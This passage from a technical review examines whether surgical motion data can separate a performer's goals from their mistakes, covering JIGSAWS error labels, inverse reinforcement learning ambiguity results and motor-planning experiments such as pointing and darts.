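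The ratings give some indication of how much the departures mattered. Suturing trials with more procedural errors had lower ratings (correlation −0.51). Among the six qualities rated, the correlation was strongest for "overall performance" (−0.62) and weakest for "quality of the final product" (−0.26, not statistically significant). The last correlation should have been stronger if the departures had usually spoiled the stitches. Perhaps many surgeons achieved an acceptable result with an unusual procedure and the rater marked them down for the procedure, but this is only a guess, given 39 trials and one rater.

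Some flags may not correspond to anything a surgeon did. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the graph leaves out some valid sequences and that the gesture labels contain mistakes. Their 2023 study of smaller motions describes a mislabeled six-second clip, labeled only "pulling suture", in which the surgeon also passes the needle to the right hand. When a hand-over has no label of its own, the program can flag the surgeon for skipping a step that the video shows.

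### Smaller motions and consistency

The 2023 study also provides a different way to compare experience levels. It counts reversals, in which one motion undoes the one before. The table gives the percentage of gestures that contained at least one:

| Exercise | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 13.2% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Knot tying | 28.1% | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| Needle passing | 16.9% | 15.9% | 20.3% |

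In suturing and knot tying, participants with more experience made fewer reversals. In needle passing, the experts made the most, largely because they often touched the needle to the ring and drew it back. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that passing the needle through the ring takes more accuracy than suturing and is less like real surgery. If so, experience in the operating room may not have helped much.

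The videos show that reversals happen for different reasons. Some surgeons misjudged depth and bumped into an object or overshot it, while others were correcting a badly held needle. In seven cases during suturing, a novice touched the thread with the left instrument and then lost contact with it. The novice was trying to move the thread out of the way while lining the needle up with the dot, but this looks like a failed grasp from the motion codes alone.

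The coding can also miss obvious failures. In knot tying, the surgeon wraps the thread around the right gripper. Wrapping and unwrapping have the same code, so if the thread comes off again, the codes don't show the reversal.

Experts and novices also differ in how consistently they move. In *Towards Data-Driven Hierarchical Surgical Skill Analysis*, Li, Mettler and Kowalewski (2015) studied peg transfer, a keyhole-surgery exercise in which the participant picks up a block with one instrument and passes it to the other in mid-air, working as fast as possible with few drops. They compared six trials by experts, six by intermediates and six by novices.

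Their program sorted the movements into three modes without being told anything about the task. In the expert trials, these modes closely matched the phases of the exercise. Experts picked up blocks at a medium speed, carried them fast and used a third mode for the hand-over, which takes the most coordination. Novices sometimes rushed the pick-up and needed more attempts. They also often slowed down while carrying the block, when they could safely have gone fast.

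To measure this, the researchers tried to predict the mode from the instrument's position. The prediction was wrong for 17.9% of points in the expert trials, 29.6% in the intermediate trials and 38.6% in the novice trials. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of experience, because the researchers used the experts' best-scoring trials and chose novice trials only from the bottom 15% of scores.

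Everyone had the same assignment, so the novices most likely carried the block slowly because they lacked skill. Someone with only the motion data could reasonably conclude that they were taking extra care not to drop it.

### Newer datasets and detectors

Researchers have since labeled errors in more realistic settings. Xu and colleagues argue that marking whole gestures doesn't work well for real operations, where an error often runs across several gestures. Two surgeons therefore independently marked the first and last frame of every error, and their results correlated at 0.87. They found an average of 46 errors per video and differed by about six on average. They then settled their disagreements together.

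Low, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) introduced MERP in *CARES*, a dataset of 20 more prostate operations. They reduced the 24 error types to six and labeled 915 errors, of which 109 were repeated attempts. Two urologists supervised the work.

For *SHANDS*, a study of open surgery, Ma, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2026) filmed 20 surgeons and 32 trainees cutting and stitching chicken tissue, three times each. The trainees first watched an expert's video and heard an explanation of the correct technique, so their task was fairly clear. One annotator marked eight types of error, and an expert surgeon checked the labels. One type is handling the thread manually, which people would rarely do by accident. It is an error because the prescribed technique forbids it, even if the trainee meant to do it and tied the knot.

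SHANDS could be useful for comparing novice and expert mistakes because it includes far more people than JIGSAWS. But Ma and colleagues have so far tested error detection only on the trainees, who make errors most often. Their best program was 68.5% accurate.

Error-detection programs have mostly been designed to find executional errors, since a graph can often catch procedural ones. Researchers usually report an F1 score out of 1, which combines the share of real errors a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

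An early program by Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, reached 0.95 on JIGSAWS from kinematic data, but this version used a separate model for each gesture and so had to be told which gesture the surgeon was performing. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, tested a version that was not given this information and got 0.70. Knowing the gesture seems to help a great deal in detecting errors, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

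Roodabeh and colleagues' program scores 0.76 on JIGSAWS. It combines video and kinematic data with written descriptions of gestures and typical errors, and assesses two seconds at a time. The main test used the same surgeons for training and testing, so the score may be lower for surgeons who weren't in the training data.

On the prostate videos that Xu and colleagues annotated, the program scores 0.746 with an accuracy of 62.3%. Both figures can be correct only if at least 55% of the two-second windows contained an error, but the paper reports about 40%. If 55% is right, a program that called every window an error would score almost as high, at about 0.71.

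Low and colleagues gave surgical instructions to general-purpose models that process images and text, but did not train them on labeled errors. The models scored 0.54 and 0.52 at identifying the type of error in two sets of prostate videos.

None of these datasets records what the performers meant to do. In each, other people watched the videos and compared the performance with a standard of good technique. Ego-Exo4D participants were also asked to report their own mistakes after the task, but the surgical error datasets have no such survey.

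Researchers sometimes add goals to the data themselves. Some descriptions in Roodabeh and colleagues' program follow a template in which a surgeon handles an object to achieve a goal but makes an error. The researchers filled in the goal based on how each gesture normally changes what the instruments hold and touch, so every surgeon who performs a given gesture is assigned the same goal, even one who is trying to do something else.

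Labels called "intentions" don't necessarily record what a surgeon meant to do. *Leveraging Surgical Activity Grammar for Primary Intention Prediction in Laparoscopy Procedures* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) labels 50 videos of gallbladder removal with six "primary intentions," such as dissecting the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder. The researchers consulted expert surgeons to choose the six, then derived the labels from existing annotations of the actions in the videos. A surgeon who dissected the wrong structure by mistake would therefore probably be labeled as having intended to dissect it.

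## Why can motion alone not separate a goal from a mistake?

A program that receives only the kinematic data does not have the standard of good technique that the error annotators used. It has to use the same movements to infer both what the person wanted and how reliably they acted on it.

Suppose that a trainee makes 100 passes with the needle, entering at the marked dot in 73 of them and just beside it in 27. Under the softmax rule, these frequencies give one equation:

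ln(0.73 / 0.27) = (Q(dot) − Q(beside)) / T ≈ 1

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. The right side is the extra reward the trainee expects from entering at the dot, divided by the choice noise T. The passes determine this ratio, but many pairs of numbers have the same ratio:

| Extra reward for the dot | Choice noise T | Enters at the dot |
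|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 73% |

The data fit both a trainee who cares very little where the needle goes in but acts very consistently, and one who cares a hundred times as much but acts very erratically. Another thousand passes would measure the 73% more precisely, but would not help show which row of the table is correct.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a person whose noise level differs from what the learner assumes behaves exactly like a person with a rescaled reward. This is harmless for a single choice, because a robot that maximizes any of the three rewards will enter at the dot.

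The noise level, T, matters when it differs between choices. Suppose a trainee inserts the needle accurately in 73% of stitches and pulls the suture gently in 73%. If T is 1 for both choices, the trainee cares equally about accuracy and gentleness. But if the fabric hides the needle tip, T might be 3 for the entry and 1 for the pull, and then accuracy matters three times as much to the trainee. A robot that has to trade accuracy against gentleness would behave differently in the two cases. A single T is also implausible for the JIGSAWS surgeons, because their error rates varied so much between gestures. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own noise level, because people attend to some features and neglect others.

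A flawless demonstrator reveals less about the strength of a preference than one who sometimes makes mistakes. If an expert enters at the dot every time, the log-odds are infinite, so the learner can tell that the expert prefers the dot but not how strongly.

The 27% may reflect deliberate choices rather than noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine learning methods with older ones from economics. Economists usually assume that people always choose their best option, and that their choices look random only because the observer lacks some of their information. The trainee might deliberately enter beside the dot whenever the fabric has puckered over it. JIGSAWS kinematics don't include the fabric, so this sensible habit would look like a 27% error rate.

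### Planners and rewards

The softmax rule is only one account of how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without assuming any such account. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which converts the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces the person's observed behavior.

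Take a trainee who pushes the needle sideways on every stitch instead of rotating it along its curve. At least five pairs fit:

| What the trainee wants | How the trainee chooses actions |
|---|---|
| A clean stitch | Sensibly, but without knowing about the curve |
| Sideways pushes, worth 1 point each | Perfectly, always taking the action with the highest reward |
| No sideways pushes, which cost 1 point each | Perversely, always taking the action with the lowest reward |
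| Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | By fixed habit, whatever the reward |
| The opposite of a clean stitch | By planning for the reverse of what they want, with the same gap in knowledge as in the first row |

All five lead to the same movements in every situation, so more recordings can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behavior. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a shortage of data.

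This ambiguity could be harmful if a robot acts on its guess. If every reward function remains possible, even the most cautious policy will, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

The softmax rule also allows a perverse planner, who usually does the opposite of what they want. If T is −1 and the extra reward for the dot is also −1, their ratio is still 1, so a perverse trainee who wants to miss the dot also enters at it 73% of the time. The usual definition excludes this case by requiring T to be zero or more. That requirement is a seemingly obvious assumption about people, but the kinematic data provide no evidence for it.

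Noise models also allow an odd reward like the one in the second row of the table. Rawat and Rust show that a learner can fit any behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A robot that maximizes this reward at each step will copy the person's most frequent action in every situation, so it will also push the needle sideways.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

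When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that our impression of which theory is simpler is misleading here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Intuitively, "the trainee wants a clean stitch but hasn't learned the technique" seems simpler than "the trainee loves sideways pushes."

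In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behavior. That step takes very little code, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The odd pairs come close to this minimum. Given a program for the behavior, a few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and a few more define a planner that picks the highest reward. The sensible pair needs more code because it has to specify which of the trainee's movements are mistakes, how bad they are, and when they happen.

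Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They point out, for example, that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that individuals change their minds about what is rational. If behavior alone were enough to identify mistakes, people should disagree less.

The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on that argument. A programmer can turn the sensible reward function and planner into their opposites by adding just one minus sign to each. Preferring short programs therefore doesn't help us distinguish a trainee who wants clean stitches from one who wants ruined stitches but chooses actions that work against that goal.

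Program length depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could be the shortest in a specially designed language, but whoever designed that language would already need to know which pair is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting the program's running time, or limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, but neither change solves the problem. One half of each odd pair is trivially simple, so a limit on that half does not exclude the pair.

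"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learning algorithm needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act that can't come from observing behavior. Examples are that surgeons rarely want to tear tissue and that people usually try again when they have failed. Human observers constantly make such assumptions and largely agree on them, which is why nobody watching a trainee would think the trainee was a perverse planner, someone who chooses the actions that serve their goals worst. The annotators who labeled gestures in JIGSAWS relied on these assumptions too.

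The theorem allows any planner, and modest restrictions on the planner can remove most of the absurd pairs, so learning goals from behavior isn't hopeless. But those restrictions have to come from outside the recordings, and the model may fit just as well when they are wrong.

### Fixing one half of the pair

An observer who knows the goal from another source can use behavior to learn about the planner. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers assumed that servers wanted to win the game, so that winning was worth 1 and losing 0. The researchers fixed this reward function and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, which let them estimate what each server believed about the chance of winning with serves in different directions. They attributed the players' poor choices to false beliefs. The same approach would work in surgery if everyone had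 really followed the task script, but it has to assume the goal to estimate skill.

Economists more often fix part of the reward function. They pick one action in each situation whose reward they think they know, and calculate the other rewards relative to it. In a study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the chosen value is wrong, the model can still match the observed behavior perfectly even though its estimated rewards are wrong.

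Watching the same person in different conditions can also help. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers have proved that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. But the proof assumes a known softmax planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planners and rewards still fit the behavior in any number of environments, because the planner can differ in each one.

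### Adding less skilled demonstrators

Trials by weaker performers can narrow the range of possible goals if the learner has some information about how weak they are. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one expert who acts optimally. They keep every reward function under which that expert's policy is optimal, and call this the feasible set. They then add weaker demonstrators, each with a known upper limit on how much less total reward they earn than the expert.

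They illustrate this with two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expert always takes the first action, so its reward must be at least as high as that of the second. This leaves half of the possible pairs of rewards. A weaker demonstrator always takes the second action and is known to lose at most 0.5 as a result, so the two rewards can't differ by more than 0.5. This removes a quarter of the remaining pairs. A limit of 0.1 would instead remove 81% of them.

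A weaker demonstrator only restricts the value of actions that they take and the expert doesn't, so one who copies the expert exactly adds nothing. A demonstrator also adds nothing if the limit on how much worse they perform than the expert is so loose that any performance would satisfy it. The most useful extra demonstrator therefore behaves differently from the expert but performs almost as well.

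An upper limit also leaves some useless reward functions in the set. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same value makes all demonstrators equally good, so it satisfies any upper limit. Excluding it requires a lower limit, such as "this trainee loses at least 0.2", and Poiani and colleagues extend their theorem to cover lower limits.

The limits concern performance under the true reward function, which the learner is trying to find, so it is hard to see where they would come from. Poiani and colleagues suggest deriving a limit from how closely the two policies match, but they say this limit holds for every reward function. If so, it can't exclude any of them.

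Another suggestion applies to a person who has the right goal but false beliefs about the effects of their actions. The limit then depends on how wrong those beliefs are, and even small errors make it too loose to be useful. In the formula, if each step counts for 95% as much as the one before, the limit excludes nothing once the person's beliefs about the effects of some action are wrong by about 1.3 percentage points of probability.

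In an earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), Poiani and colleagues proved that the inference problem is never easier to solve to a given accuracy with extra demonstrators than with one expert. It can require many more samples when the weaker demonstrators act unpredictably.

JIGSAWS doesn't meet these conditions. None of its participants can safely be treated as optimal, because its two experts received the lowest average rating in suturing. The ratings could be used to estimate how much worse one trial was than another, but only on the rater's scale.

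*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an optimal expert. The method builds a feasible set of reward functions for each imperfect demonstrator and keeps only the functions that appear in every set. It still requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. When these limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them.

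### What two skill groups can test

Novices and experts can provide a partial check on the idea that they share a goal and differ only in noise. Suppose that researchers record two choices: whether the surgeon backs out of a slanted entry, and whether the needle goes in at the dot. The table gives the frequencies, with log-odds in brackets, for the novices and for two possible groups of experts:

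| Group | Backs out of a slanted entry | Enters at the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 62% (0.5) | 73% (1) |
| Experts at Hospital A | 88% (2) | 98% (4) |
| Experts at Hospital B | 88% (2) | 73% (1) |

The novices and the Hospital A experts could have the same goal, because the second log-odds is twice the first for both groups. If backing out is worth 1 more than pushing on, and the dot is worth 2 more than a miss, then a T of 2 produces the novices' log-odds and a T of 0.5 produces the experts'.

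Different values of T can't explain the difference between the novices and the Hospital B experts. The novices' choices imply that hitting the dot matters twice as much as correcting the slant, and these experts' choices imply that it matters half as much. Changing T multiplies both of a group's log-odds by the same number, so it can't change which is larger. With only one choice, the test couldn't rule out a shared goal if both groups had positive log-odds, because different values of T could explain any gap between them.

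A failed test doesn't prove that the groups have different goals. The noise may differ between the two choices, as it does between gestures in JIGSAWS, or one group may hold a false belief. Skill can also change which action is best. A novice who expects to fail at the second entry too has good reason to continue, even with the same goal as an expert. The test therefore works best for choices that have little effect on later steps.

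Passing the test proves even less, because the log-odds of the two groups could be perfectly proportional if both had learned the same bad technique. The learning algorithm would then infer that everyone prefers that technique.

JIGSAWS is also too small for this test. Its ten expert suturing trials contain about 40 stitches, made by only two people. If experts enter at the dot 98% of the time, there is almost an even chance that none of the 40 stitches misses, and the log-odds would then have no finite estimate.

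### Random and systematic errors

The softmax rule describes random errors, which more data helps to average out. For example, a surgeon with a slight tremor misses to the left on one stitch and to the right on the next, so the average over many stitches is close to the intended point.

A systematic error goes in the same direction each time. Suppose a trainee misjudges depth through the robot's viewer, so the needle always goes in slightly to the left of where they aim. A learning algorithm compares two goals, "enter at the dot" and "enter to its left", and starts with equal odds for each. With a reward difference of 1 and a T of 1, each entry on the left multiplies the odds in favor of the second goal by about 2.7. After five stitches, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favor of the wrong goal.

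Lowering T makes this worse. If the trainee is labeled "expert" and the learner halves T to 0.5, the odds in favor of the wrong goal are about 22,000 to 1 after five stitches. Raising T only slows the learner down, because the evidence still favors that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise criticize methods that assume noisy but otherwise rational choice for being misled by repeated mistakes.

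A false belief about the instrument can make a mistake look like a goal, because the person may be acting rationally on that belief. A trainee who thinks the needle follows the direction of the wrist will push it sideways carefully and consistently. Many newer methods learn directly from recorded actions and their results without modeling the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume the person's expectations are correct, which is a poor assumption for a beginner.

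Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that opposite goals can lead to the same action when the person's beliefs also differ. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he does have it.

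They add that in practice people could tell a goal from a mistake by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. The surgical equivalent would be to show the trainee exactly where the needle went in and then record the next stitch. Someone who had misjudged the depth would probably adjust, while someone who wanted to enter on the left would not. This assumes that people use new information sensibly, which is a much weaker assumption than that their beliefs were correct from the start. JIGSAWS can't provide this comparison because every surgeon worked with the same equipment and camera angle throughout.

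Kim and colleagues tested what happens when demonstrators are ignorant rather than noisy. They simulated travelers crossing a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each leading directly to another square. Each traveler knew about just one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. The researchers then measured how far from optimal the truly best behavior appeared under the reward function that each method recovered, where zero is ideal:

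| Method | One traveler | Twenty travelers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard noise-based method | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.389 | 0.043 |

Adding travelers barely helped the noise-based method, probably because one traveler used each portal and up to 19 walked past it, which made walking past look like the preferred choice in the pooled data. Kim and colleagues' method required only that no traveler fall too far short of the best possible performance, so the rarely used portals could still be valuable. But Kim and colleagues had to supply that limit, and they chose among the remaining reward functions by comparing the travelers with a policy they assumed was much worse.

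A small language model trained on five simulated demonstrators, who each understood only one arithmetic tool, showed a similar pattern. The model was supposed to prefer the correct answer to one with at most one faulty step. On average, it did this in 70% of comparisons with the paper's method and 32% with the noise-based method, which is worse than guessing.

Some researchers have tried to model demonstrators in more detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), for example, criticizes an earlier method for treating demonstrators as merely noisy approximations of experts.

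### How accurate must the model of people be?

No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model causes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives how far a person's behavior can depart from each of the three most common models before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward function. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how large the resulting errors can be, including when the model has the right form but the wrong parameter values.

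In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small biases in behavior that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behavior. Under those conditions, better models of people would reliably lead to better estimates of their goals.

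A small change in behavior can cause a large change in the log-odds. A surgeon who enters at the dot 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6, and one who does so 99.99% of the time has log-odds of 9.2. These rates differ by less than one percentage point, but for the same T the learner will infer that the second surgeon cares twice as much about the dot. Small mistakes in modeling very reliable people can therefore distort how the learner weighs one aim against another.

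*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more reassuring result for people who are only slightly mistaken. It assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behavior in every environment. With enough data, the learned reward function then works about as well in new environments as the person would. If a trainee always enters a little to the left of the dot, a robot using the learned reward function would do much the same.

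## What do motor tasks with a known goal show?

Researchers who study movement can set the goal in advance by paying participants for outcomes. They tell participants that touching one region earns points, touching another loses them, and the points are converted to money at the end. The tennis study, by contrast, had to assume that servers want to win. When the researcher sets the goal, the remaining differences between people mostly reflect how well they plan and how steadily they move.

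These studies usually measure steadiness as the standard deviation of a person's landing points around their aim. Steadiness differs from choice noise. A person with zero choice noise picks the best aim every time but can still miss, because their hand doesn't move exactly as intended.

### One goal, different aims

Suppose a person has to touch a strip 10 mm wide. A touch between 0 and 10 mm earns 1 point, a touch below 0 loses 5, and a touch beyond 10 earns nothing. Touches follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on where the person aims, with standard deviation s.

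To find the best aim, researchers multiply the points for each landing place by the chance of landing there and add up the results. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* gives the general formula:

G(a) = ∫ f(x) N(x | a, s²) dx

G(a) is the average gain from aiming at a, f(x) is the points for landing at x, and N is the Gaussian distribution around the aim.

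In this example, moving the aim slightly to the right keeps some touches from landing below 0. Each of these is worth 6 points, because it earns 1 instead of losing 5. The same move pushes other touches past 10, and each of those loses 1 point. The two effects cancel when touches are six times as dense at 10 as at 0:

exp(−(10 − a)²/2s²) = 6 exp(−a²/2s²)

Taking logarithms gives 20a − 100 = 2s² ln 6, so the best aim is

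a = 5 + (ln 6/10) s² ≈ 5 + 0.179 s²

| Standard deviation s | Best aim | Average points at the best aim | Average points when aiming at 5.2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 5.2 mm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 mm | 5.7 mm | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 mm | 7.9 mm | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 6 mm | 11.5 mm | 0.24 | −0.37 |

Two people with the same goal but different steadiness should therefore aim at different places. An unsteady person who copies the steady person's aim of 5.2 mm earns about half the points they could, or even loses points. Once s exceeds 5.3 mm, the best aim is outside the strip, and an observer who assumed the average landing point was the goal would conclude that the person was trying to miss the strip.

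A rater who counted hits would also be misled, because the worse plan would get the higher mark. With s = 4, aiming at 7.9 mm puts 68% of touches in the strip, incurs a penalty on 2.5% of touches, and gains 0.56 on average. Aiming at the middle of the strip would put 79% of touches there, but it would raise the penalty rate to 10.6% and cut the average gain to 0.26.

A researcher who doesn't know the penalty can infer it from the aim. If the penalty is c points, the best aim is 5 + s² ln(1 + c)/10, so an aim of 7.9 mm with s = 4 implies a penalty of 5. The inferred penalty depends heavily on s. With the same aim, a researcher who wrongly believed that s was 3 would infer a penalty of 23, and one who believed it was 5 would infer a penalty of 2.

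The unsteady person's touches give a more precise estimate of the penalty. Suppose that each person makes 100 touches and the researcher knows s. For the person with s = 1, the average landing point has a standard error of 0.1 mm, and shifting it by that much in either direction changes the inferred penalty to 1.2 or 15. For the person with s = 4, the standard error is 0.4 mm, but a shift of that size changes the inferred penalty only to 3.7 or 6.7. The steady person has little reason to avoid the penalty, so its size barely affects where they aim.

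All of this assumes that people know how unsteady they are. Someone with s = 4 who thinks it is 3 will aim at 6.6 mm. An observer who knows the true s will infer a penalty of 1.7 instead of 5, so overconfidence looks like caring less about the penalty.

### Do people choose the best aim?

In experiments published in 2003, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy had people reach for a touch screen that showed two partly overlapping circles, one green and one red. Touching the green circle earned 100 points, and touching the red one lost 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition. People had 700 milliseconds, too little time to be sure of hitting the spot they aimed for. When the penalty was large, they shifted their average landing point away from the red circle, and they scored close to the maximum possible given how much their landing points varied.

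In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, people also aimed away from the penalty when their scatter changed during the experiment. The red penalty circle appeared above, below, left or right of the target, and the average landing point moved in roughly the opposite direction each time.

People can also balance speed and accuracy well. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), the value of a target fell steadily to zero over time, at one of two rates. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal.

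Near-optimal earnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the overconfident person in the example above, who aims at 6.6 mm, still earns 91% of the maximum. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that the early pointing studies weren't very sensitive tests of whether people know their own scatter.

People make more mistakes when payoffs are less symmetric. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* describes an earlier experiment in which people aimed optimally when the payoffs were symmetric and the best aim was inside the target, but badly when the payoffs were asymmetric and the best aim was inside the penalty region. The newer study tested whether practice would fix this, and ten of its fifteen participants still aimed suboptimally after nine days and 2,250 trials.

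One possible reason is that people underestimate their own scatter. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* tested this with a fast out-and-back reach on a pen tablet. Showing participants their own scatter didn't correct their aim, so underestimating it probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another explanation is that people like risk. Studies with asymmetric payoffs have often found people aiming closer to the danger than they should. If so, part of the goal is still unknown, because the payoffs set the number of points for each outcome but not how much people value those points. Competing against someone brought people closer to the best aim, as the title of *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* indicates. But competition may also change the goal, since a player who wants to beat an opponent doesn't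 always want the highest average score.

The results with asymmetric payoffs are more worrying for inferring goals, because surgical payoffs are rarely symmetric. Going slightly too deep can be much worse than stopping slightly short.

### Darts and the best target

Darts provides a similar test outside the laboratory, because the rules fix the score for every part of the board. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, calculated where a player should aim to get the highest average score. Most players aim at the triple 20, the highest-scoring region, but this is best only for accurate players, such as those whose throws scatter by about 5 mm. With 25 mm of scatter the best target is the triple 19, and with 60 mm it is a spot slightly below and to the left of the centre.

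The layout of the board explains the change. The 20 sits between the 5 and the 1, so near misses score less there than around the 19, which sits between the 7 and the 3. A poor player who always aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points per throw, less than the 12.8 they would get if their darts landed at random on the board.

*Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* (2024) found that the best place to aim can jump from one part of the board to another as a player's accuracy changes. The triple 20 and triple 19 are about 20 cm apart, so two players with the same goal and almost the same accuracy can have very different best targets. Near the jump, however, the two targets give almost the same average score, so a player's choice between them is weak evidence of their goal. The paper finds gains of up to 7.5 points per turn from aiming at the best spot instead of always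 at the triple 20, but at intermediate levels of scatter the choice of strategy begins to matter very little.

Tibshirani and colleagues first measure a dart player's scatter to work out where that player should aim. The player throws about 50 darts at the double bullseye, the small circle in the middle of the board, and enters only the scores. Because the player has been told where to aim, the researchers can estimate accuracy from these scores without guessing the player's goal in a real game. Their program then produces a personal map of the best targets.

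Records of actual matches don't have this advantage. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) points out that a professional's average landing point may differ from the target. Suppose a player has two darts left in the turn and needs a double 5 to win. Landing just inside the double ring scores a single 5, which leaves an odd number, so the player can't win with the last dart. But missing the scoring area leaves the double 5 available. The player may therefore aim slightly towards the outer edge.

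If the researcher assumes the player was aiming at the centre of the double 5, this shift looks like a bias in the throw. If the player was really aiming at the average landing point, there is no bias and the player is more skillful than the first assumption suggests. The paper describes this as a minor problem for modeling matches, which is reasonable because a match model only needs to predict where darts land. The problem would matter more to someone using the same throws to infer what the player wanted to hit.

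Skill can also change while the data are being collected. *Darts Analysis* (2025) examined a season of throws by amateurs, many of whom had hardly played before. If early throws count as much as later ones, a player who improved during the season will look less accurate than they now are.

### How much does a miss matter?

In studies of pointing and darts, the researcher knows the payoffs and tests whether people respond to them correctly. Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, instead inferred how bad errors of different sizes seemed to a person. They did this by controlling how the person's errors were distributed and measuring the person's average position.

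Their method relies on skewed errors. Suppose that each shot lands to the right of the aim by one of four distances:

| Distance to the right of the aim | Share of shots |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 40% |
| 1 cm | 20% |
| 3 cm | 20% |
| 6 cm | 20% |

Someone who cares only about exact hits should aim straight at the target, because 0 cm is the most common error. Someone who wants the smallest average miss should aim 1 cm to the left, because the median error is 1 cm. Someone who wants the smallest average squared miss should aim 2 cm to the left, because the mean error is 2 cm. Squaring gives the rare 6 cm errors much more weight. If the errors were symmetric, all three could aim at the same place, and where they aimed would not show which goal each one had.

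Körding and Wolpert had people steer a virtual pea shooter while the computer controlled the skew of the shots. The inferred penalty for a miss rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors, but more slowly for large ones. A single power of about 1.7 fitted the data well. People therefore gave less weight to occasional large misses than they would under the squared-error formula used in many models of movement.

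Later experiments partly support this. In *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, 24 people tracked a target under skewed noise, and their typical response fell between the predictions of the plain and squared costs. Three formulas that were more flexible fitted better than either, but their fits did not differ significantly from each other, so the data narrowed down the cost without identifying its exact form.

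The inferred cost also depends on the feedback people receive, even in a very simple task. According to *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, people behave as if minimizing squared error when they see how far they missed, but as if maximizing hits when they are told only whether they succeeded. A trainee who sees every misplaced stitch may therefore appear to have a different goal from one who hears only "pass" or "fail".

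### Tolerance, noise and covariation

Better aiming and steadier movement can both reduce a person's errors, so a falling error rate doesn't show which one has improved. *Accuracy and Variability in Goal Oriented Movements* (Müller and Sternad, 2004) divides improvement into three parts. The task is a virtual version of skittles, in which the player swings a ball on a string around a post to hit a target on the other side. When the player lets go from a fixed position, the angle and speed of release determine the ball's whole path, so researchers can plot each throw as a point on a graph of angle and speed. Many combinations hit the target, and they form a curved band on the graph.

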